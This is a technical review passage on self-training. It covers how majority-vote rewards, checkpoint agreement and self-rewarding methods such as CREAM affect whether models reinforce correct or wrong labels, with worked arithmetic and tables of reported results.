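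### Majority voting as a toy model

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

A toy model makes the dynamics easy to follow. Take one problem with two possible answers, and let p be the chance that the current version answers correctly. Five samples vote. The next version's chance of a right answer equals the chance that at least three of the five are right:

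next p = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table shows two starting points over four rounds. Agreement here is the chance that one answer from the new version matches one answer from the previous version.

| Round | Chance of a right answer, starting at 0.60 | Chance of a right answer, starting at 0.40 | Agreement with the previous version, either start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
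| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 95% |

The agreement figures are identical for the two starting points, but by the fourth round almost all the answers that successive versions agree on are right in the first case and wrong in the second.

A set of problems will usually contain both kinds. If 700 problems start at 0.60 and 300 at 0.40, average accuracy rises over the four rounds from 54% to 70%, which is the share of problems on which the right answer led at the start. A developer who checked only the average against true answers would think the run had succeeded, even though the model now gives a wrong answer almost every time on 300 problems that it used to get right 40% of the time.

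Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive the same pattern for the smaller, continuous updates of reinforcement learning. In their equation, the chance of a right answer rises if it is above one half and falls if it is below, so one half is an unstable equilibrium. The equation also shows why an error becomes hard to correct. When all the samples give the same answer, they earn the same reward, and the method makes no update because it learns from differences in reward. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all five samples in a vote will contain it 77% of the time. Those votes leave the error unchanged, and nearly all the others reinforce it.

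Among other simplifications, the toy model replaces the result of each vote with an average, whereas in a real run a single vote fixes the label. A problem with a starting accuracy of 0.40 has a 32% chance of getting the right label in the first round, and that label can raise its accuracy above one half. The toy model also assumes that accuracy moves all the way to the majority's accuracy in each round, but real updates may stop short. In one setting that *SIMIT* (2026) analyses, exact updates after the first change nothing, although a wrong majority still leaves the right answer less likely than it was.

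With more than two possible answers, a model can settle on the right one even if that answer's initial probability is below one half. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves, for an idealised model that learns each problem separately, that almost every run settles on the answer with the highest initial probability, provided the pressure to spread probability evenly over the answers is weak. Almost every run will therefore settle on the right answer if it starts at 0.30 and seven wrong ones start at 0.10 each, but on a wrong answer if that one starts at 0.45 and the right one at 0.40. Strong enough pressure keeps the model from settling on any answer, which lowers agreement but does not favour the right answer over the others.

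The toy model's most important omission is that training on one problem can change the answers to others. Wilson and colleagues looked at 134 hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them absent from training. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of the 66. That is about three times as many changes as sampling noise alone would produce, whereas the toy model predicts no changes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports an extreme test in which the majority answer stayed wrong on the training problems while scores on other mathematics tests improved.

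### When similar items correct an error

If a network gives similar items similar labels, correct labels on some items can outweigh a wrong label on another. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, work out when this happens. They call two items neighbours if a small alteration of each, such as a crop or a slight change to the pixels, can produce the same image. Their training objective rewards the new version for fitting the pseudo-labels and for giving each item the same label after any such alteration.

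If ten photographs of cats are all neighbours and one is mislabelled "dog", calling all ten "cat" contradicts one pseudo-label, while calling all ten "dog" contradicts nine. The new version therefore does better by correcting the error. But if sixty photographs of hairless cats are all mislabelled "dog", and they are neighbours of one another but of hardly any other cats, calling all sixty "dog" contradicts no pseudo-labels and causes almost no inconsistency between neighbours, so the error survives.

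The expansion condition quantifies this difference. A class has expansion factor c if every sufficiently small group of its items, together with its neighbours, is at least c times as large as the group alone. Scattered errors have many neighbours outside their group, so c can still be large. The hairless cats have almost no neighbours outside their group, so c is close to 1.

The theorem requires that the earlier version mislabel less than a third of every class and that c be greater than 3. A factor above 1 is not enough, because wrong labels can also spread to their correctly labelled neighbours. For the version that best meets the objective,

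new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where μ is the share of items so close to another class that a small alteration can change their true label. In this bound, c also cannot exceed one over the largest error rate in any class. If the earlier version errs on 10% of each class, c is 6 and μ is zero, the new version errs on at most 4%. If c is only 3.5, the guarantee weakens to 8%.

The proof considers the items that both versions get wrong. If there are too many, expansion implies that they have an even larger set of neighbours with correct pseudo-labels. To be consistent, the new version must mislabel those neighbours too, so it contradicts more pseudo-labels than the objective allows. Without the consistency requirement, the new version could copy every pseudo-label and return to the fixed point.

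A developer can't easily check whether the condition holds, because it concerns every image that could occur, and the images in a training set usually lie too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead searched the output of an image generator and found examples of misclassified images with correctly classified neighbours. That makes the condition plausible for photographs. It is less clear what would serve as correctly labelled neighbours in mathematics, where a model that misunderstands a method may get every similar problem wrong in the same way.

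Other theorems also assume that the first version is reasonably accurate. Amini and colleagues describe one showing that, if the first version of a linear classifier has an error rate below a fixed constant, self-training on enough unlabelled data brings accuracy as close as desired to the best possible.

When self-training corrects errors, successive versions disagree on the corrected items. A version that cuts the error rate from 10% to 4% can agree with its predecessor on at most 94% of items. Once the corrections run out, agreement can rise again. The remaining errors are then likely to be the clustered ones, and successive versions will agree on those.

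### Few rounds and many rounds

Wei and colleagues' theorem covers one round of training. In *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, Takahashi (2026) analyzes many rounds in a simpler setting, where a linear classifier has to separate two overlapping clouds of points. The first version learns from correct labels. Each later version learns from its predecessor's labels on a fresh batch of points, with a penalty on large weights to keep it from staying at the fixed point. The analysis uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that mathematicians have not fully justified, so Takahashi presents the main results as predictions, which closely matched simulations.

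With only a few rounds, it works best, as one might expect, to discard uncertain labels, use nearly hard labels for the rest, and let the classifier change a lot in each round. With many rounds, soft labels and a very small penalty work best, because they keep each version close to the one before. The pseudo-labels then act mainly as a "continuity constraint" on the new version, and improvement accumulates through many small changes.

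Small changes work well because they filter out noise. If the penalty has strength λ, the useful part of an update is proportional to λ, while the effect of noise in the data is proportional to λ². With λ at 0.01, a hundred rounds add up to a substantial improvement and only about a hundredth as much noise. To a first approximation, the classifier's alignment changes in each round by

change in M = λ × C × M × (1 − M)

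M measures how closely the classifier's dividing line matches the best direction, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. C is a positive number under Takahashi's assumptions. M climbs towards 1 if the first version has learned anything useful, but stays at 0 if it starts there.

But M is the square of the alignment, so it is also positive for a classifier that points the wrong way. In Takahashi's exact solution for one common loss, the alignment never changes sign, so a classifier that began worse than chance would converge on the reversed direction and mislabel as many points as possible. This corresponds to starting at 0.40 in the toy model.

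When training is spread over many rounds, agreement between adjacent versions is high by design. If each round changes the labels of 0.1% of items, adjacent versions agree on 99.9% of them, whether or not the changes are improvements. Over 256 rounds, the same rate could change the labels of up to about a quarter of the items. Comparing versions many rounds apart would therefore show far more of the change, but not whether it made the labels more accurate.

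Unequal classes cause a further problem. The final classifier performs almost as well as one trained on the same amount of data with true labels when the two clouds are equally common, but falls well short when they are not. The penalty gradually shrinks the weights but not the constant term that the classifier adds to every score. Eventually the constant can outweigh everything else, so that the classifier puts every point in the same class and successive versions agree perfectly. Takahashi largely fixed this by keeping the constant at the value the first version learned from correct labels and by moving gradually from soft to hard labels. With both changes, accuracy came close to that of training on true labels even when one class made up only 20% of the data.

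## Checkpoint agreement tested on data with known labels

The most direct way to test whether stability predicts correctness is to withhold some items' true labels from training, record how stable the network's label for each item is across checkpoints, and then compare those labels with the true ones. The results may show only that stable labels are right more often than unstable ones, or they may support the stronger claim that stable labels are right at a known rate. Suppose that 5% of stable labels and 40% of unstable labels are wrong on one dataset, and that the figures are 30% and 60% on another. Stable labels are right more often on both datasets, but a developer without true labels cannot tell whether 5% or 30% of the stable labels are wrong.

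### Early learning and late memorisation

The usual explanation for why stability is informative is that networks learn some things earlier than others. Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues (2019) describe this in *SELF* for training sets with wrong labels. Early in training, a network learns patterns that many items share. Given enough time, it also memorises the wrong labels.

If an annotator labels a photograph of a cat "tiger", training on other cat photographs moves the network's prediction for it towards "cat", while training on its own label moves the prediction towards "tiger", so the prediction fluctuates. A correctly labelled cat photograph causes no such conflict, and its prediction settles early. By the end of training, the network may have memorised the wrong label, and the predictions for the two photographs then look equally stable.

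The practice of combining a network's past predictions dates from 2016, when Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, introduced a running average for each item:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × current prediction

Training then penalises the network for departing from this average. With 4,000 correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10 and the rest unlabelled, the method cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.16%. A variant that only compares two predictions made at the same moment, under different random distortions, reached 12.36%, so very little of the gain came from using past predictions. Past predictions helped more on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where they lowered the error rate from 6.65% to 5.12% with 500 correct labels.

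Laine and Aila also found that the penalty has to start at zero and grow slowly over the first 80 passes through the data. If it grows too fast, the network gets stuck in a solution that does not classify the images meaningfully. Consistency over time helped only after the network had learned something from the correct labels.

SELF uses the running average to filter out wrong labels. After each round of training, it compares every label in the original dataset with the most likely label under the averaged predictions, and keeps the original only if the two match. If they differ, the image stays in training without its label, which can return in a later round.

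Averaging delays the effect of memorisation but does not prevent it. Suppose α is 0.9 and the average probability of "tiger" is 30%. If the network's prediction jumps to 90% and stays there, the average rises to only 36% after one pass but exceeds 50% after the fourth. Nguyen and colleagues therefore end each round once accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving. That set also contained wrong labels, but they were unrelated to the individual mistakes in the training set, so memorising those mistakes did not improve the score. Validation labels generated by the network itself would not be independent in this way.

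The table shows the final network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images after training on sets with 40% or 80% of the labels randomly changed. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.2% | 41.4% | 53.2% | 19.9% |
| Filter using current predictions | 87.4% | 49.6% | 61.4% | 23.4% |
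| Same filter, with averaged network parameters | 93.8% | 57.4% | 71.7% | 38.6% |
| Full method, with averaged predictions as well | 93.7% | 69.9% | 72.0% | 42.1% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the filter uses averaged predictions. Averaging made almost no difference when 40% of the labels were wrong, but it added 12.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 when 80% were. The better final network is indirect evidence that the filter with averaging kept a cleaner set of labels, but it doesn't measure what share of those labels was wrong.

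Early learning protects less well against errors that follow a rule. In a test on CIFAR-100, Nguyen and colleagues changed 40% of the labels to the next category in the list. The final accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 66.7% for the same type of network when the wrong labels were random. A repeated mistake is a regular pattern, so a network can learn it along with the correct patterns. A model's own mistakes are more likely to resemble these rule-based errors than random ones.

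### Ranking images by the stability of their masks

In *ST++*, Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2021) used stability to choose pseudo-labels for image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel in an image to produce a mask. They trained a network on human-labelled images and saved checkpoints one third and two thirds of the way through training and at the end. Each checkpoint then produced a mask for every unlabelled image, and the image's stability score measured how closely the two earlier masks matched the final one.

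The measure of similarity is intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both masks assign to the class by the number that at least one does, then averages these ratios over the classes. If two masks each label 100 pixels as "cat" and share 80 of them, the score for that class is 80/120, or 67%.

Yang and colleagues compared the masks with human-made ones on Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The masks of the more stable half of the images scored over 15 percentage points higher than those of the less stable half, with every amount of labelled data they tried. This is direct evidence that stability can rank images by the quality of their masks, but it doesn't guarantee that the accepted masks are good, because the method always accepts half of the images, however poor their masks are.

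The benefit to the trained network was much smaller than the gap in mask quality. ST++ first retrains on the stable half of the images, then relabels the other half with the improved network and trains on everything. To test whether stability or the two-stage procedure caused the improvement, Yang and colleagues also split the images at random.

| Human-labelled images | One stage, all images | Two stages, random split | Two stages, stable half first |
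|---|---|---|---|
| 662 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| 1,323 | 73.3% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| 2,645 | 75.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% |

Selecting by stability beat the random split by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The gain may be modest partly because the method later trains on the less stable images too, with improved masks.

### Abstaining where checkpoints disagree

A selective classifier can decline to answer. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022), the classifier decides whether to answer based on how often, and how late in training, earlier checkpoints gave a different label from the final one. The test images are not used in training, and computing the score requires no true labels.

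On CIFAR-10, the final network mislabelled 6.07% of all test images, but only 1.83% of the most stable nine tenths and 0.34% of the most stable seven tenths. The test set has 10,000 images, so about 440 of the 607 errors were among the 1,000 or so least stable images.

Rabanser developed the method further in a thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). With T checkpoints, the revised instability score is

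instability = sum of (t/T)^k over every checkpoint t whose label differs from the final label

where k sets how much more a late disagreement counts than an early one. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, an image whose label differed only at the first two checkpoints scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it differed only at the eighth and ninth, it scores 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. In the experiments, the labels of correctly classified images tended to settle early, while those of misclassified images kept changing until near the end.

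The heavy weight on late checkpoints does not contradict the account of late memorisation, because these test images had no training labels for the network to memorise. For an image in the training set, late agreement may only show that the network has memorised the label it was given.

The shares of wrong labels below are calculated from the accuracy the thesis reports on four image collections. Food101 contains photographs of dishes, and Stanford Cars contains photographs of car models.

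| Dataset | All images | Most stable 90% | Most stable half | Most stable tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Food101 | 18.9% | 14.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.9% | 19.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

The ranking is strong on all four. Out of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, about 249 have wrong labels, and only 27 of those are in the more stable half. In the less stable half, about 44% of the labels are wrong.

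The error rate among stable labels varies by dataset. In the most stable half, it is 27 times as high on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. A stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate. On Stanford Cars, 1.4% of labels in the most stable fifth are wrong, compared with 1.5% in the most stable tenth, so some errors are among the network's most stable predictions.

Rabanser and colleagues do not formally guarantee correctness, and they acknowledge that an item's labels can converge on a wrong answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* adds that the raw scores rank items by risk but need calibration before they can support a guarantee. Calibration requires some true labels. For example, a developer who checks 500 stable items and finds 27 errors can estimate the error rate at 5.4%, plus or minus about two percentage points. This estimate also applies to further items from the same source if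 the same checkpoints label them.

The thesis also compares checkpoints with ten networks trained independently from different starting points. The error rates below are for the half of the images that each method rated most reliable.

| Basis for choosing images | CIFAR-100 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Final network's confidence | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Agreement between checkpoints | 5.4% | 3.0% |
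| Average confidence of ten networks | 5.2% | 3.6% |

In ordinary supervised training, the checkpoints of one run can identify errors about as well as ten separate networks. The thesis explains this by treating late checkpoints as approximate samples from the many networks that fit the training data about equally well. If those networks disagree on an item, the data do not determine its label. Agreement shows that the data favour one label, but that label may still be wrong if the data are misleading.

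Checkpoints also vary less than separately trained networks, because the late checkpoints of one run are mostly variations on a single solution, while independent runs can arrive at quite different ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* warns that a very large network, or an aggressive schedule for changing the size of training steps, can make the checkpoints almost identical. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that a label is correct.

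### Correct answers that language models lose

Research on language models has since shown that a final answer can be worse than an earlier one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning in some runs and correct solutions from a larger model in others. They saved eight checkpoints per run and recorded which benchmark questions each checkpoint answered correctly. The table shows the results for the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are sets of mathematics problems.

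| Benchmark | Right at the end | Right at one or more checkpoints | Right earlier, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| GPQA | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |

The measure in the last column ranged from 6.4% to 56.1% across these three benchmarks and all the training runs. The paper's abstract describes this range as a share of final errors, but the figures are shares of all questions. The three values in the table correspond to about 60%, 32% and 62% of final errors.

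The GPQA figures are less striking than they look, because GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options. A model that guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would answer 90% of the questions correctly at least once. Lucky guesses are much rarer on the mathematics benchmarks, where the model has to produce the answer.

Li and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right but not whether wrong answers matched, so their results do not give the accuracy of the answers on which all checkpoints agreed. All checkpoints can give the same wrong answer only on questions that none of them gets right, so this happens on at most 10.4% of MATH-500 questions and 41.3% of OlympiadBench questions. Comparing checkpoints could flag the lost answers, which an earlier checkpoint got right and the final one got wrong, because the answers differ.

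Li and colleagues also tested voting across checkpoints. On the 2024 AIME, the most common of 64 answers from the final checkpoint was right on 13% of the problems. When they drew the 64 answers from all eight checkpoints, the share rose to over 21%. An answer that recurs across training is evidently better supported than one that recurs only at the end. Most of the winning answers were still wrong, but they only had to be the most common, so unanimous answers may have been more accurate.

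A vote among three checkpoints also beat a vote that combined the final checkpoint with two models from other developers. The margin was more than 4 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 9 on two other sets of competition problems. The other two models may have been weaker at these problems, so this result does not show that checkpoints make more independent errors than unrelated models do.

### What changes when the model writes its own labels

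In all of these experiments, the checkpoints came from training on labels or answers from outside the model. The segmentation and selective classification studies also compared checkpoints on items that had no labels in training. In self-training, the model trains on its own labels for the items being compared, so those labels may stay the same across checkpoints only because the model is copying them.

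If a later version copied all of a network's CIFAR-100 labels, 24.9% of which were wrong, the error rate among stable labels would also be 24.9%, compared with 5.4% for the most stable half in the supervised run. An error rate measured on supervised checkpoints therefore cannot be applied to later rounds of self-training without a new check against true labels.

Early learning also protects less against wrong labels that the network generates itself. If an annotator mislabels one cat as a tiger, the label conflicts with what the network learns from other cats, and this conflict can make its prediction fluctuate. The prediction may not fluctuate if the network itself produced the label "tiger", because that label already fits the patterns it has learned.

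Yang and colleagues designed ST++ to limit copying. It takes its stability scores from the first training run, which uses no pseudo-labels. During retraining, it also distorts the unlabelled images, such as by changing their colours or blanking out patches, so that the new network cannot simply repeat the old one's responses. With 1,323 human-labelled images, these distortions raised the score of the one-stage method from 71.4% to 73.3%.

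Other methods compare or combine predictions from several rounds. Schröder and Heyer (2024), in *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning for Text Classification*, review several methods that alternate self-training with requests for human labels. One of these, AcTune, combines an item's pseudo-labels from several rounds to reduce the effect of fluctuations. This can correct a mistake that appears in only one round, but not one that persists across every round.

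VERIPS, another method in the review, keeps a confident pseudo-label only if the current model agrees with a model trained without any pseudo-labels. The second model cannot have learned errors from earlier pseudo-labels, so its agreement is better evidence than agreement from the previous self-trained version. But both models learn from the same human labels and can make the same mistakes where those labels are wrong or too few.

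## An experiment that trains on the agreement between two iterations

The most direct experiment on version agreement within self-training is CREAM (Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model). It builds on the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, who reported that a 70-billion-parameter model improved at both writing and judging answers over three rounds. With models of about 7 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that the gains could fade or reverse after a few rounds, and suspected that the models were training too confidently on unreliable preferences. CREAM compares how two successive versions rank the same answers, and trains less strongly on the resulting preferences when the rankings differ.

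### One round of training

The main experiments used Llama-3 and Llama-2, two openly available models from Meta. M0 is the original model, and M1 is the same model after training on about 3,400 human-annotated examples. Each later round has five steps:

1. The current version writes five answers to each prompt.
2. It scores the five answers and ranks them from best to worst.
3. The previous version scores and ranks the same answers.
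4. Kendall's tau between the two rankings gives a consistency rate for each prompt, and C is the average over all prompts.
5. The best and worst answers in the current version's ranking form a preference pair. The next version trains on every pair, with weight C on the current order and weight 1 − C on the reverse.

To produce M3, for example, M2 writes the answers, and both M2 and M1 rank them.

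CREAM scores an answer by taking its log-probability under the version doing the ranking and subtracting its log-probability under M0. If M2 is ten times as likely as M0 to give one answer, but only twice as likely to give another, the first ranks higher. Wang and colleagues chose this score instead of prompting the model to grade answers in words because small models grade poorly when prompted. With prompted grades, plain self-rewarding lowered Llama-3's average benchmark score from 80.24 to 77.17 in two rounds.

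Suppose there are only two prompts, and the two versions' rankings match on nine of the ten pairs of answers for one prompt and on three of the ten for the other. The consistency rates are 0.9 and 0.3, so their average, C, is 0.6, and each preference pair trains with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The preference labels always come from the current version, and the previous version influences training only through C.

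### Near-ties and label smoothing

Wang and colleagues first consider a developer who has several separate reward models, which are models that score answers. These models would often rank two answers of similar quality differently, and the differences would show which preferences to distrust. A self-rewarding model has no separate reward models to compare, so CREAM compares its rankings with those of its previous version. The ranking of two nearly equal answers should flip between versions, and training firmly on either ranking would teach the model a distinction that does not exist.

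The blend of the two orders limits how firm the new preference can become. Let q be the probability that the new version assigns to the current order of a pair. The loss on that pair is

loss = −C × log q − (1 − C) × log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q equals C. With C at 1, the method reduces to ordinary DPO, and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 100%. With C at 0.9, the loss is 0.33 when q is 90% but rises to 0.47 when q is 99%, so training discourages near-certainty. This technique, known as label smoothing, replaces a fully certain label with one that leaves some probability for the alternative.

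Giving the ordinary loss a smaller weight would not have the same effect, because it mostly slows training, and the loss still keeps falling until the preference reaches 100%. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the ordinary loss by 0.25, Llama-3 averaged 81.32 after two rounds, compared with 83.37 for CREAM.

### Benchmark results

Wang and colleagues tested the models on three sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), one set about social situations (SIQA) and one set of mathematics word problems (GSM8K). The training prompts included questions from the training portions of all five sets, without their answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. For the last row, an external reward model ranked the answers, with help from the correct answers to the training questions.

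| Method | Llama-3, one round | Llama-3, two rounds | Llama-2, one round | Llama-2, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| CREAM with a hand-set C | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| External reward model | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

On Llama-3, CREAM scored 3.1 points above M1's 80.24 and 2.7 points above plain self-rewarding. It beat plain self-rewarding on all five benchmarks, most clearly on GSM8K (81.73 versus 77.48).

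On Llama-2, CREAM mainly prevented damage. Plain self-rewarding lowered the model's score by about nine points, while CREAM raised it from 49.25 to 50.51. The external reward model raised it to 59.35, a gain about eight times as large, so better labels could have improved the model much more. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 rose from 54.67 to 57.46 with CREAM and fell to 49.33 without it.

Wang and colleagues continued the Llama-3 runs to a sixth version. The last column below shows the consistency rate they report for the step from the version in the row above to the version in that row.

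| Version | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM | CREAM's consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 80.24 | 80.24 | – |
| M2 | 80.99 | 81.72 | 0.39 |
| M3 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 0.92 |
| M4 | 79.32 | 83.65 | 0.87 |
| M5 | 75.55 | 83.08 | 0.89 |
| M6 | 68.59 | 82.73 | 0.81 |

CREAM peaked at M4 and then lost about a point in two rounds, while the baseline lost more than ten. This is the strongest result in the experiment. Something in CREAM keeps a small model from getting much worse when it is trained on its own preferences, but it is less clear that the cause is information about which preferences are correct.

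### Why consistency rose from 0.39 to 0.92

The consistency rates above come from the paper's breakdown of training samples over the six versions. In a separate table comparing CREAM with plain self-rewarding, CREAM's figures are 0.73 for the first interval and 0.92 for the second, and 0.39 is plain self-rewarding's figure. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their released code trains M2 on the agreement between M1 and M0, so a possible explanation is that the 0.39 is the agreement between those two versions.

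If so, part of the rise to 0.92 comes from a change in CREAM's scoring. M0 cannot be scored against itself, because every answer would get zero, so in the first round CREAM ranks M0's answers by raw log-probability. But M1's scores subtract M0's log-probability. An answer with a high log-probability under M0 therefore ranks high on M0's list but is pushed down M1's list, which lowers agreement regardless of the answers' quality.

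In the next comparison, both versions' scores subtract the same log-probability. M2 also starts from M1's parameters, so its scores retain most of what M1 had learned. Suppose M2's scores were M1's scores plus random noise with a quarter of their standard deviation. If M1's scores and the noise are both normally distributed, the consistency rate would be about 0.92. The model could therefore produce the observed rate even if it had learned nothing about quality between M1 and M2.

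The value of 0.39 raises another difficulty. A weight below one half favours the reversed order, so with C at 0.39 the loss is lowest when M2 slightly prefers the answer that M1 ranked worst. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the reliance on reversed preferences is not heavy. Their theory, however, does not call for any reversal. It derives the blend from a penalty of strength λ that pulls every preference towards 50%, which gives

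C = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ)

The formula equals 1 when λ is zero and approaches one half as λ grows. CREAM sets λ to the share of answer pairs on which the two versions disagree and replaces the formula with the approximation 1 − λ, which is close only when λ is small. At 8% disagreement, the formula gives 0.93 and the approximation gives 0.92, but at 61% they give 0.73 and 0.39.

Llama-3's average still rose from 80.24 to 81.72 in that round. If the weight really was 0.39, the model improved on the benchmarks while training slightly against its own labels, so the improvement can't be evidence that those labels were right.

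### Agreement set beside ranking accuracy

Wang and colleagues also tested how often each version picked the better of two answers. They used pairs from the self-rewarding process whose correct rankings were known, and pairs from RewardBench, a public test of preference judgments. CREAM was more accurate than the baselines on both, but no version exceeded 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A preference between two answers is a two-label problem, so the earlier arithmetic applies. Suppose M1 and M2 are each right on 70% of pairs and agree on 92%. Then they are both right on 66% of pairs and both wrong on 26%. The error overlap is 87%, and 72% of the agreed preferences are correct, compared with 70% without any filter. This is only an illustration, because the accuracy and agreement figures come from different sets of pairs. Still, a consistency rate of 0.92 can occur even when both models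 make the same error on about a quarter of all pairs.

Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect a large overlap. They argue that C will hardly ever fall to zero because each version trains on preference data from the one before, so consecutive versions tend to behave alike. This makes a complete reversal of the preferences unlikely, but the later version may also share the earlier one's mistakes, and their convergence theorem does not rule that out.

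Higher benchmark scores are also weak evidence of better labels, because the benchmarks measure the model's answers rather than its preferences. After two rounds on Llama-3, the run with the external reward model averaged 82.12, below CREAM's 83.37, even though it had correct answers to help with the ranking. Its average had been 83.09 a round earlier, and almost all of the fall came from GSM8K. Better labels therefore do not always give better scores, and a model can answer more questions correctly while many of its preferences between answers remain wrong.

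### One weight for every prompt

CREAM uses a single value of C in each round, so a prompt on which the two rankings match exactly gets the same weight as one on which they are completely reversed. The main experiment therefore tests whether average agreement is a good guide to how much smoothing a round needs, but it does not test whether agreement on a particular pair means that its label is correct.

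This makes the comparison with a hand-set C harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried hand-set values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. CREAM's measured value in the second round was 0.92, so training at 0.9 should be nearly identical, but the best hand-set run finished two points behind. Some of that gap may come from starting the round with different M2 models, or from letting C change between rounds. It may also be ordinary variation between runs, but the results include no estimate of that variation.

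In one test, an external reward model replaced M0 as the comparator for training M2. Llama-2 then did better on four of the five benchmarks, and its average rose from 48.83 to 50.16. Llama-3 did better on only two, and its average fell from 81.72 to 81.58. Wang and colleagues conclude that Llama-3 is consistent enough to serve as its own comparator. But the external model changed C without correcting any preferences, so the result shows that Llama-2 benefited from a different amount of smoothing.

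The agreement measure affects training by changing the smoothing level. With Spearman's rank correlation instead of Kendall's tau, Llama-3 averaged 82.14 after two rounds. A stricter measure, which counts only whether both versions pick the same best and worst answers, gave 81.41. All three measures beat plain self-rewarding, which suggests that a range of smoothing levels helps.

Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using agreement prompt by prompt. One gives each prompt its own C. The other trains at full confidence on prompts whose consistency rate exceeds a threshold and smooths the labels for the rest.

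| Treatment of the preference pairs, Llama-3 | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full confidence in all (plain self-rewarding) | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Separate C for each prompt | 81.16 | 82.24 |
| Full confidence above 0.5, smoothing for the rest | 81.48 | 82.27 |
| Full confidence above 0.9, smoothing for the rest | 81.73 | 83.38 |
| Average C for all prompts (CREAM) | 81.72 | 83.37 |

Using a separate C for each prompt did about a point worse than using an average that discards the differences between prompts. It should have done better if agreement were a precise guide to individual labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to noise, which is plausible because each prompt's consistency rate is based on only ten pairs of answers. The result therefore does not show that agreement on individual prompts is uninformative, but the variant closest to "trust the labels on which successive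 versions agree" was not the one that worked best.

The threshold results are slightly more favourable to agreement. With five answers per prompt, a rate above 0.9 means that the two rankings are identical. Full confidence in those prompts did no harm, but extending it to every prompt above 0.5 lowered the score by about a point after two rounds. Identical rankings may therefore mark better labels than similar ones. However, the higher threshold also smooths more prompts, which alone could explain the difference. Comparing the accuracy of high-agreement and low-agreement preferences would separate the two explanations, but none of these variants does so.

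### Comparing with the past for contrast

Later methods use a model's earlier versions in other ways. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a related problem with near-ties. As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. In plain self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its initial size over four rounds. DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers, so the training signal weakens as they become more alike.

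The method keeps the preferred and rejected answers distinct by taking them from different versions of the model. The current version and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current version scores all fourteen. The current version's highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one. The original model's lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one, unless one of the current version's answers scores lower.

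Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which generates seven more answers. If the current version scores one of these above its own best answer, the new answer replaces it as the preferred one. The current version then trains on the updated pairs to become the next version.

After two rounds of training with this method, Llama-3.1-8B won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended replies, with GPT-4o as judge. Plain self-rewarding reached 19.7% after four rounds, which required about the same computation. Most of the benefit came from the past version, since the method still reached 29.1% after four rounds without the future model. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the advantage was much smaller, with 33.7% for the method and 32.9% for plain self-rewarding.

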